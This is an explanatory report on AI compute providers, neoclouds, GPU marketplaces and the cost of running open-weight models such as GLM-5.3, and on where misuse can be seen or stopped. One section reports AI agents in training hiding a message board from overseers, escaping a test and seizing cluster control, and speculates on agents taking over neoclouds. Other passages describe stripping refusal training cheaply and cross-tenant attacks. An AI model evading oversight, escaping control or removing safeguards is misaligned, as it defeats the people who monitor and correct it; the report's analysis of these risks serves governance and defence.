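# AI compute providers outside the major labs and the spread of powerful models

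## Where oversight of an AI model sits, from chip to user

A compute provider is any person or company whose chips run AI work for others. Providers range from general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which the industry calls hyperscalers, to a person who rents out one server. The strongest AI models run on services that their developers control, so a few major labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them) decide who uses those models and for what. Other capable models are free to download, and anyone with enough hardware, rented or at home, can run them. Who can see or stop misuse therefore depends on who holds the model file and who operates the machine it runs on.

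### Weights, training and inference

The file consists of numbers called weights, which hold what a model learned in training. During training, a developer passes vast amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is the most compute-intensive part of development. Training a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability of its time) often takes thousands of specialised chips in one facility. Running the finished model is called inference. The chips combine a user's prompt with the weights to produce an answer. The usual chip for both training and inference is the GPU, a processor originally designed for computer graphics. Developers can also train a finished model a little further on new data, which is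 called fine-tuning.

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Copying the weights afterwards costs next to nothing, so the developer's decision whether to release them matters a great deal. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a hosted chatbot or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training code and data, and Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions to Llama.

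A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a defining feature of the risk. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, produced the framework together. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Deletion does little to stop people who saved a copy or find one that someone else has reuploaded.

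Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share. A supplier can withhold chips from a buyer, and regulators can count chips and detect large clusters of them. Much of the interest in compute providers comes from this difference, because hardware is the only scarce ingredient left once a model's weights are public.

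### The supply chain

The chain begins with the chip maker. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI companies use, other firms manufacture them, and a few companies dominate several of the steps. A chip maker knows its direct buyers, but many chips go to resellers, typically distributors or manufacturers that build them into servers. Once a reseller sells a chip on, the chip maker has to rely on the reseller's records to know where it is.

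The machines are installed in a data centre, which supplies power, cooling, network connections and physical security. Its operator may own the chips inside or rent space to a company that does.

The next layer is the cloud company that rents out chips. Hyperscalers do this alongside much other business, while newer firms called neoclouds do little else. The customer decides what to run on the rented machine. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the provider usually looks after the building, hardware and network, while the customer looks after its own data, software and users.

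An inference host loads an open-weight model itself, on chips that it owns or rents, and charges for the output by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to a ready-made model from their definition of a compute provider, which is narrower than this report's. The distinction is also useful for oversight, because a host handles the text of every request, while a company that rents out bare machines normally does not.

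The application, such as a coding assistant or a companion chatbot, sits on top, followed by the user, who may never learn which model produced an answer or whose chips it ran on. A marketplace can add another layer by passing requests to hosts. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

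A single company can cover several links in the chain from chip to user. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents out computing power, trains its own models and sells applications. On a much smaller scale, a person running a model on a good gaming computer is the data centre, host and user at once.

### What a major lab can do because it serves its own model

A lab that serves a closed model holds the weights, and every user has to go through the lab to use the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example because it has published a fair amount about what it does in this role.

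Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits malware, weapons design, fraud and much else. ConductAtlas (2026), a tracker of company policies, dates this version to 12 November 2026. The policy applies to people who use the company's apps, developers who use its API, and customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud or an authorised reseller. Anthropic also began asking certain users to prove their identity in spring 2026, as Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported.

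Filters run while the model is answering and may block an output. Logs let staff review earlier activity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company required customer data to be kept for 30 days for Fable 5, a model from June 2026, so that it could study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The company can respond to a suspected violation with a warning, a slower service, a suspension or a ban.

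Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed about 398,000 appeals in the same period, and the company reversed about 42,000 bans. It also sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse reports, most of them after software matched an upload to known material. It is hard to tell how much dangerous use the bans prevented, because one person can open several accounts and the grounds for a ban include being under 18 or signing up from an unsupported country.

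A lab can also limit a model to vetted customers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, it restricted a second model, Mythos 5, to partner organisations in its Glasswing programme, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Security researchers and life scientists can also apply to Anthropic for access with adjusted safeguards.

Finally, a lab can withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, which it said was the only way to be sure of complying. It disputed the grounds for the order, arguing that the jailbreak at issue was narrow and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month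 (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and Anthropic restored access worldwide. The order took effect on a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it was reversible. An equivalent order to the developer of an open-weight model would not stop the copies people had already downloaded.

Any of these checks can fail. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it relies on making jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and on quickly catching those that succeed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews work in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through the developer's own fine-tuning API.

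### Which checks depend on the weights and which on the hardware

Whoever operates a model and receives the requests controls account verification, request filtering, logging and user bans. An inference host running an open-weight model can do all of this if it chooses to, but the model's developer cannot, because it never receives the requests. Tse and colleagues make the same point about customer checks, input and output filters, and deployment oversight, and conclude that distribution platforms, hosts and the businesses that deploy the model have to take on this work.

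Operating a model and owning the chips it runs on are separate roles. Customers can also use Claude through other companies' clouds, where Anthropic's terms still apply. Owning the chips alone gives a company the blunter power to cut off the machine.

A company can restrict a model to vetted customers, or withdraw it, only if no one else has the weights. A host can drop an open-weight model or turn a customer away, but the customer can go to another host that has the same weights. The developer can control access only until it publishes the weights. Z.AI did so with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access and an API, and published the weights last.

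Terms of use fall in between. A developer can attach a licence to open weights but cannot see who breaks it, and Tse and colleagues note that the restrictions are often missing from modified versions that people upload.

The model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests is the one safeguard that comes with the weights, but it is also the easiest to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues did something similar with only about a hundred training examples. These were older models, but removal has since become easier. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), it once took time and deep expertise but had become "dramatically more accessible and popular" by spring 2026.

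### One request in four places

Suppose a user sends four places the same request for working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

On a major lab's service, the model will probably refuse a harmful request. If it does not, a filter may block the answer, and monitoring may flag the account later. The lab has an account record, usually with a payment method and perhaps an identity document. It can ban the user and change its filters for everyone else the same day.

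An inference host can read the requests it receives, so it could filter and log them in the same way. Whether it does depends on its own policy and the law where it operates. It knows only what the user provided at sign-up, and a user it bans can open an account with another host.

On a rented GPU server, the user installs the model and talks to it directly. The provider holds billing details and technical data on how the hardware is running. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that such data would probably let a provider recognise large-scale training or inference, and they proposed that providers act as intermediaries for regulators, much as banks do against money laundering. But a provider could not check the details of a workload, or shut off one particular model, without looking at the customer's code or data. In the technical data, a server writing ransomware looks much like one translating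 documents. The provider can easily close the whole account, but it needs some other reason to suspect the customer. Confidential computing, a set of techniques that would let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest of it, might partly solve this problem.

When someone runs a model at home, their requests stay on their own computer. The site that supplied the weights may have a record of the IP address that downloaded them, but many other people download the same weights, and it is uncertain how many of them run models at home. Police can seize the computer, but usually only after a victim has come forward.

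| Where the request goes | Who sees the request | Who knows the user's identity | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major lab's service | The lab, plus any application in between | The lab or its reseller, from account and payment records and sometimes an identity check | The lab, by blocking the answer, banning the user or withdrawing the model |
| Inference host | The host, if it looks; the model's developer does not | The host, as far as its sign-up details go | The host, though the user can move to another |
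| Rented GPU server | The user alone, unless the provider inspects the machine | The provider, from billing records | The provider, by closing the account, if it has a reason to |
| Home machine | The user alone | Nobody who could link the user to the request | Nobody at the time |

An unmodified model may still refuse in all four cases. But on the rented server and the home machine, the user chooses the model and can choose a version without refusals.

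People also have ordinary reasons to want this privacy. Open weights let users run a model without sharing data with third parties, which NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, counted as a benefit. A lab's filters can also block legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

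### "Lightly regulated" and "non-state"

A lightly regulated provider has few AI-specific duties. For example, no AI law requires it to find out which models its customers run. A non-state provider is one that no government owns or directs. Hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and hobbyists are non-state, even when they sell to governments, but national supercomputing centres and military clusters are not. The two categories overlap, but some non-state providers are not lightly regulated, since a hyperscaler may have heavy obligations under its government contracts.

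Neither label implies that anyone is breaking the law. In 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later if necessary. Heim and colleagues list several laws not specific to AI that already bind compute providers: duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material, data protection rules such as the EU's GDPR, and legislation against terrorist content. Sanctions and contract law also apply to providers. The ransomware author in the example commits a crime by using the ransomware on a victim, regardless of which of the four machines was used to write it.

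Some AI-specific duties apply to open models. Under EU rules described by Tse and colleagues, developers of open-weight models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents, and someone who changes a model significantly can take on a developer's duties. These duties fall on whoever makes or alters the model, not on the company that rents out the server. If one party releases a model, a second strips its safeguards, a third hosts the result and a fourth misuses it, the fourth is plainly liable, but how much responsibility the other three bear is unsettled.

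## Companies and marketplaces that rent out AI chips

Several hundred companies rent out AI chips, by the hour or on contracts that run for years. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis that rates these providers, lists 323 as of September 2026, up from 124 in the firm's first survey two years earlier. The list includes hyperscalers. In October, Elon Musk spoke of more than 200 neoclouds (Osmonbekov, *Elon Musk warns more than 200 AI cloud companies face 'guppy-level death'*, 2026). The total is roughly 200 to 320, depending on the definition.

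### Neoclouds

A neocloud typically owns its chips and leases its data centres. CoreWeave, the largest, served customers from 49 data centres in spring 2026 and leased nearly all of them, according to Measured AI's *Neoclouds*. Many of the landlords are former bitcoin miners. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts CoreWeave's active data centres at 850 megawatts and names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as other major neoclouds.

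In October 2024 SemiAnalysis described a couple of dozen newcomers with little capacity, little experience of running data centres and higher borrowing costs than their larger rivals. Some are regional companies whose customers want to keep their computing out of the US and China for legal or privacy reasons. The industry calls this "sovereign AI". Such projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks companies, rather than governments, own most of them.

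Neoclouds own a modest share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes Chinese companies, xAI, research centres and businesses with their own machines as well as every neocloud, so the neoclouds' share must be well below 29%. These ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again to its own customers, who may not know who owns the machines.

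The biggest customers are the major labs. OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, and Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026 (Gibson, *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure*, 2026). But Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. LlamaIndex, which extracts data from documents for banks, law firms and insurers, is a more ordinary customer. It owns no GPU cluster, so it rents from CoreWeave and fine-tunes open-weight models on its own data (Stevens, *Neocloud demand shifts as AI startups prioritize burst capacity*, 2026). About three quarters of its computing is inference and the rest is training.

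### Marketplaces and token networks

A marketplace rents out machines that belong to other people. Vast.ai works this way, as does the "Community Cloud" tier that RunPod offers alongside its ordinary rentals. The chips range from data-centre models to old gaming cards. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* counted 98 kinds of chip on the two sites in mid-November 2026, the cheapest at under three cents an hour.

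The marketplace usually runs the accounts and collects payment, while someone else has the machine. Information that a single cloud company would hold is therefore divided between them. The hardware's owner may not know who the customer is, and the customer has to trust a stranger who could open the case and copy the disk. Brokers and resellers, which SemiAnalysis counts as a separate part of the market, add more intermediaries between the owner and the customer. On one provider's monitoring system, SemiAnalysis's testers found "tenants of tenants", customers of a company that was itself renting.

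Token networks replace the company in the middle with software. Owners connect their machines to the network, which assigns them jobs and pays them in its own cryptocurrency. On NetMind, for example, contributors add idle GPUs and earn NetMind Tokens, which customers can spend on training, inference or GPU rental, according to SourceForge's *Compare the Top Cloud GPU Providers in the USA* (2026). Akash, Golem, Render and Bittensor are older, broadly similar networks. The network may identify an owner only by a wallet address.

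Some networks do check their operators' identities. In *RATIO1*, Damian, Bleotiu and colleagues (2025) describe their own network, where every machine operator has to pass an identity check. The operator's verified wallet holds a licence tied to a single machine, and a machine without a valid licence will not start. The network records each job on a blockchain and can expel operators who fall below its standards. Damian and colleagues compare the operators to franchisees or ride-sharing drivers. They also write that it is unclear what happens when someone uses machines illegally on the rival networks they looked at. They have a competing product to sell, so this is weak evidence about any particular rival, but the problem is real. Amazon can suspend an account that hosts illegal content or attacks another site, while a network with no central operator may have nobody to do that.

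Ratio1 checks the identity of the people who supply machines. This protects customers from bad operators but does not monitor what customers do. The hardware on such networks can also be modest. Ratio1 accepts laptops and requires at least a multi-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

### From sign-up to control of the machine

A lab that wants tens of thousands of chips negotiates a contract with a neocloud, whose lenders look at the lab's credit before they pay for the machines. Someone who wants only one chip for an afternoon opens an account online, adds a payment method, picks a machine from a list and receives login details, often within minutes.

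Hyperscalers sometimes require an extra approval step. Amazon's cloud makes customers apply for a quota before they can use most types of GPU. When AIMultiple, a research firm, applied in a trial, Amazon approved it for all the H100 and A100 types within a day. A check that quick probably does more to ration scarce chips than to find out what customers want them for. Proposed know-your-customer rules would require providers to ask customers for more information.

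The customer then gets a container, a virtual machine or a "bare metal" server. A container is an isolated space on a machine whose operating system other customers may share. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, which isolates the customer more strongly. "Bare metal" is the physical server itself. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report that most providers give customers dedicated machines with root access, meaning full administrator control. A customer with root access can remove most monitoring software the provider left on the machine.

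A security mistake at one provider showed some of what a provider can see of its customers' activity. The provider gave the SemiAnalysis testers a dashboard for their own machines, but the dashboard's access key worked for every customer. The testers could see how busy each customer's GPUs were (many were idle), how full the disks were and what the customers had named their projects. They could also see statistics from vLLM, a popular program for running language models, including the number of requests it had handled. These details reveal more than the hardware data that Heim and colleagues discussed, but they do not show what anyone asked the model.

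Providers can sometimes see more than statistics. On another cluster, the provider confirmed that its own key opened every machine without a password, so it could have read the customer's files. Whether staff may do so depends on the contract and the provider's internal controls. Nanos and colleagues list staff access without the customer's permission among the bad designs they found. To look for misuse, a provider would need some of the same access that worries honest customers.

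### Prices

Nvidia's H100, the market's benchmark chip, rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 on an index of actual transactions. The median advertised rate among 34 sampled providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those rates, a server with eight H100s costs about $530 to $680 a day. Newer chips cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200 in late November, but this is an "implied" price and is not directly comparable to the H100 figures.

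Marketplaces can be far cheaper. In early December, the *Cloud GPU Rental Live* index listed an AMD MI300X, a data-centre chip with 192 gigabytes of memory, for 50 cents an hour on RunPod's Community Cloud. The lowest prices are volatile because a few listings can set them. On Vast.ai, the lowest price for a GTX 1660, an old gaming card, rose to about twelve times its previous level within one week in November.

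The direction of prices is less clear. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis index showing that H100 rents fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, and Feeley saw no sustained recovery a year later. But Nanos and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that GPU supply had "gone to zero", and EconoTimes reported rising H100 prices in late November. Buyers in late 2026 were paying for scarce chips, though this does not show what the chips will be worth later.

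### Debt and consolidation

The neoclouds are financially insecure despite high demand. CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt and $5.5 billion of cash at the end of June 2026, and it borrowed another $4.2 billion in September. By then, its customers had signed contracts worth well over $100 billion. Osmonbekov reports that the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a more than 60% chance that it would default within five years. Such estimates tend to be too high because sellers of the insurance charge for taking on risk as well as for the expected loss.

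In much of this borrowing, a neocloud signs up a customer, borrows against the contract and the chips it will buy, and repays the loan from the rent. In Feeley's hypothetical example, a company borrows $700 million against a cluster worth $1 billion. If the cluster's resale value falls as far as H100 rents did, it will be worth about $430 million after two years. The loan is safe as long as the customer keeps paying and the company can refinance. If lenders refuse, the company has to repay a large debt from a few years of rent.

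Lenders became more reluctant in autumn 2026. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the bond market to improve, according to *Neoclouds Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026).

Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with neoclouds for loans, predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among them. CoreWeave replied that lenders can tell speculative capacity from companies with creditworthy customers and signed contracts. Gartner, a research firm, forecast that more than 80% of neoclouds would lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026). Osmonbekov describes the same forecast as 80% ceasing to operate, which is a stronger claim because a neocloud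 can keep renting out its chips after a larger company buys it. In June Gartner had also expected neoclouds to take 20% of the AI cloud market by 2030, as Gibson reported in *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (2026). The two forecasts are compatible if a few large neoclouds get most of the business.

CoreWeave's own borrowing costs support this. In March it borrowed at 2.25 percentage points over a benchmark rate. In August it paid 5.5 points over the benchmark for a loan that relied on customers with weak credit ratings or none, according to Feeley. The difference is $32.5 million a year on a billion dollars borrowed.

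This gives a neocloud a strong reason to prefer large, well-known customers and to know who they are. A provider that can't attract such customers has to find others to fill its machines, and one that is short of cash has less to spend on security staff or on investigating a suspicious account. It may also hesitate to turn away anyone who pays in advance. These are guesses based on incentives, not a documented pattern, and while chips are scarce, even a weak provider can be selective. The pressure would be greater in a glut, which the investor Chamath Palihapitiya expects in 2027.

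Consolidation could make oversight easier or harder. If hyperscalers and a few strong neoclouds buy up the rest, there will be fewer companies to supervise, and most of them will have compliance departments. But Feeley expects buyers to value a failed neocloud mainly for its site and power connection and to treat the chips as surplus stock. Some of those chips could then end up with small resellers or on marketplaces, where they would be harder to track.

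### What SemiAnalysis found when it tested security

SemiAnalysis ran its ClusterMAX 3.0 tests from April to July 2026, testing 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and giving many sellers of single machines a lighter check. The full review, published on 23 September, covers 77 providers and draws on interviews with more than 200 customers. Nanos and colleagues had already published the security findings on 30 August.

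The testers acted as ordinary customers. They checked the software on each cluster against lists of versions with known flaws, looked for configuration mistakes, and in some cases built a working attack to show that a flaw could be exploited. They used only flaws that were already public, some of them more than three years old. To demonstrate attacks on other customers, they targeted a second account that they controlled.

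They found several ways for one customer to reach another's systems or data. At some providers they broke out of a container and took control of the machine underneath it, although a virtual machine around the container limited the damage. At one provider a badly configured internal network revealed 532 machine names and endpoints, including those of other customers' systems. The faulty dashboard key exposed data about banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the intelligence agency of the country where the tests took place.

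In the worst case, a provider ran many customers on shared machines under one copy of Kubernetes, the software that schedules work across a cluster. The provider's software was more than two years out of date, and a control service on each machine was reachable from the public internet. In an afternoon, the testers built an attack that let one customer run code in another's account. One customer on the same machines was an inference host that sells open-weight models through OpenRouter, and an attacker could have read the prompts people sent to it. An attacker who could also change the answers might have inserted harmful commands, which a coding agent with few restrictions would run on the user's computer.

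Reused servers are another weak point. Many contain a network card that is itself a small computer with its own operating system. Wiping the server doesn't wipe the card, so a malicious customer could leave software on it that affects the next customer. Nvidia's default settings treat the server's administrator as trusted, and on a rented server the administrator is often the customer.

These results are individual cases and cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. The providers knew SemiAnalysis would rate the clusters they supplied, so they may have prepared them better than usual, though one provider blamed a fault on its rush to get the machines ready for the test. SemiAnalysis also sells research about this industry. Still, the flaws were old, the attacks worked, and in every case the testers saw the fix or received written confirmation of it. The provider whose faults exposed the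 intelligence agency fixed them within a week.

SemiAnalysis gave medals to 19 of the 77 providers in its September ranking and a "participation ribbon" to another 15. The ranking considers speed, reliability, support and price as well as security, so a provider without a medal may still be secure. It covers managed clusters, so it largely excludes marketplaces and token networks.

Criminals have since broken into some companies in this part of the market. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list November breaches at Lightning AI, which rents out GPUs, and Fireworks, an inference host whose customers include Cursor, Notion and Uber. They argue that Anthropic's efforts to stop distillation, the training of other models on Claude's output, have made neoclouds and inference hosts targets.

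### Could AI agents take over a neocloud?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, read the August findings as a warning about AI systems themselves. He wrote on 1 September 2026 that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity, and that the next time agents escape control "they'll try taking over a neocloud to run more copies". Sutskever, whom Nanos and colleagues describe as a neocloud customer, called on neoclouds to strengthen their defences and on companies with strong cyber models to help them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a broader warning in November that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

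For Sutskever's scenario to happen, agents would have to escape the system meant to contain them, break into a provider, get a copy of a capable model and keep it running without anyone stopping them.

The first two steps have happened, though the victim was not a neocloud. According to Nanos and colleagues' timeline of the OpenAI incident, agents in training began using a package server as a shared message board on 12 May and gained internet access through it two weeks later. OpenAI discovered the message board on 4 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, and cleared it, but the agents had a new one four days later. By 11 July they had administrator control of several Kubernetes clusters at Hugging Face, and many neoclouds also run Kubernetes. Agents that went undetected for more than seven weeks inside a major lab might well go undetected at a small provider that updates its software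 once a month.

The case is weaker for the other steps. OpenAI says the agents were fixated on finding the answers to a cybersecurity test, which they took from Hugging Face's database. That goal is very different from copying themselves. Hugging Face contained the attack within days. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) says AI systems have already broken in and broken out, but in October 2026 he still classed full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near.

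A frontier model would also need its weights, which are very large files that labs guard closely. Agents built on an open-weight model would not have this problem, but they would still need chips, and renting chips with stolen money might be easier than breaking into systems that have them.

Views differ on how much AI has changed hacking in general, even within SemiAnalysis's work. In August, Nanos and colleagues looked for a surge in newly reported software flaws and found no clear change in most of the statistics. By the end of November, they were writing about the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity.

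### How much of the problem lies in the tail

Oversight is probably not weakest at the largest neoclouds. Their main customers are major labs, which have valuable weights to protect and enough bargaining power to insist on strong security. Nanos and colleagues report that these labs take bare-metal clusters, require proof of authorisation for every connection, and generally give the neocloud only read access to its own systems. An intruder would face the lab's defences as well as the provider's.

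Size does not guarantee good security, however. In one comparison, Microsoft's Azure passed all four version checks, while an unnamed provider in the lowest medal tier failed every one. But in another environment, Azure's Nvidia driver was out of date. Together was the only neocloud the testers knew of that pays outsiders to report flaws. A strict contract with a lab covers that lab's machines but does not oblige the neocloud to look closely at an unknown customer who rents a single server.

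How much small providers matter depends on the danger. AI agents that wanted to run thousands of copies of a large model would need a large cluster, and most of those belong to hyperscalers and the bigger neoclouds. But a person who wants to run one model that doesn't refuse requests needs a server or less, which small providers can easily supply despite their small share of the world's chips.

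## Running and hosting a powerful open-weight model

To run quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. If it doesn't, the machine keeps fetching parts of the model from slower storage, and an answer that should take seconds can take many minutes. The amount of memory a large open-weight model needs therefore largely determines how many chips a person has to rent to run it, and so how much they pay.

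GLM-5.3, which Z.AI released in August 2026, is a good example because anyone can inspect its files. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) for the full model. Z.AI's documentation page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists 320 billion for a smaller, cheaper model with a similar name. Some catalogues put the full model at 744 billion, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* labels the series "744B-class", but the published files contain 753 billion.

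### Memory for the weights

The basic calculation is:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

GLM-5.3-Flash takes up 640 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a common precision for training. It takes up 320 GB at 8 bits and 160 GB at 4 bits. One H100 chip has 80 GB of memory.

Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, much like rounding them. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number 16. To limit the rounding error, engineers usually give each small block of weights its own scale, so that the few available values cover the range of weights in that block. Models typically lose little quality at 8 bits. At 4 bits, they often do noticeably worse on hard tasks but usually remain useful.

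The full GLM-5.3 already comes mostly in 8-bit form. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3* file record lists 751.2 billion parameters at one byte each and nearly all of the remaining 2.1 billion at two. The formula gives 755.4 GB, and the stored files total 755.7 GB. They would take a little under two hours to download over a gigabit internet connection.

Other people then compress the weights further. The model card links to 37 quantized versions of the full model. For the Flash model, a user called vcruz305 offers *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF*, which they describe as the first working conversion to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. It includes a 4-bit version that users can download and start with a single command. Such files tend to be somewhat larger than the formula predicts because they also contain the scales and keep some sensitive parts at higher precision.

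### Working memory

The chips also need room for the conversation. As a model reads a prompt and writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store grows with the length of the conversation (the context), and each simultaneous user needs a separate one:

working memory = bytes per token × tokens in each conversation × number of conversations

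APXML, a site that estimates hardware requirements, lists 3,744 kilobytes of memory per token in its entry for *GLM-5.3*. At that rate, a conversation of about 8,000 tokens would need 29 GB. A conversation of a million tokens, the longest the model supports, would need nearly 4,000 GB, or about five times as much as the weights at 8 bits. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the model keeps its intermediate results uncompressed. GLM-5.3 compresses them, so the real requirement is much lower, though it still grows with the number of users and the amount of text.

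A host can save memory by limiting the length of conversations, which may be why two hosts sell GLM-5.3 with very different limits. Featherless AI's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists a limit of 32,000 tokens, while SiliconFlow's *GLM-5.3* lists the full one million.

### Why a model can be cheap to run but hard to store

GLM-5.3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain separate blocks, called experts, and a small component in each of these layers picks a few of them for each token. Vultr, a cloud company that offers the model, lists 256 experts, with eight used for each token. The model uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters to produce a token, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Flash model uses 18 billion of its 320 billion.

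This design cuts the computation per token to roughly a twentieth of what a conventional model of the same size would need. It doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. A single fast chip may therefore have plenty of computing power for GLM-5.3 but too little memory to load it.

### From memory to rent

The table converts these figures into H100s, at the implied price of $2.95 per chip-hour that EconoTimes gave for 28 November 2026. The third column counts the chips needed to hold only the weights. The fourth allows for a more realistic set-up with room for working memory. Large models usually run on whole servers of eight chips. SMM (2026), a Shanghai company that publishes commodity prices, uses a server with eight 80 GB H100s as the standard unit for its index of Chinese rental prices.

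| Model and precision | Weights | H100s for the weights alone | Realistic set-up | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 16 bits | 640 GB | 8 | 16 H100s | $47.20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 8 bits | 320 GB | 4 | 8 H100s | $23.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 4 bits | 160 GB | 2 | 4 H100s | $11.80 |
| GLM-5.3, 16 bits | 1,507 GB | 19 | 24 H100s | $70.80 |
| GLM-5.3, 8 bits | 753 GB | 10 | 16 H100s | $47.20 |
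| GLM-5.3, 4 bits | 377 GB | 5 | 8 H100s | $23.60 |
| One trillion parameters, 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 25 | 32 H100s | $94.40 |
| One trillion parameters, 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 | 16 H100s | $47.20 |
| One trillion parameters, 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 | 8 H100s | $23.60 |

The Flash model has to be split across two, four or eight H100s, so it needs more chips than dividing its size by the memory of one chip suggests. The full GLM-5.3 in its published 8-bit form needs two H100 servers, which cost about $1,130 a day. At 4 bits it fits on one server, which costs about $570 a day. A trillion-parameter model needs the same number of servers as GLM-5.3 at each precision, but leaves less memory for conversations.

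Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, enough to hold GLM-5.3 at 8 bits with about 370 GB left over. EconoTimes put the price of an H200 at $6.88 an hour, or about $55 an hour for the server. The customer pays a little more than for two H100 servers but doesn't have to split the model between two machines. For the 16-bit version, APXML recommends 16 H200s.

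These rents could easily be out of date within weeks. At October's median advertised rate of $3.53, every H100 figure in the table would be about a fifth higher. EconoTimes reported that the H100 price was still rising in late November, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply around the same time.

Marketplaces offer cheaper but less convenient hardware. On 3 December, *Cloud GPU Rental Live* listed a Vast.ai machine with eight RTX 4090 gaming cards and a total of 384 GB of memory for $3.74 an hour. The 8-bit Flash model would fit on it with 64 GB to spare, at about a sixth of the cost of the H100 server. It would probably run more slowly, because gaming cards exchange data with each other less quickly than data-centre chips do, but that may not matter to a single user who is willing to wait.

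A home computer can hold a much smaller model. A model with 30 billion parameters takes 15 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on an RTX 3090, a 24 GB gaming card that Nvidia released in 2020. At 8 bits it needs 30 GB and doesn't fit. In early December, people without this card could rent one on Vast.ai for 17 cents an hour.

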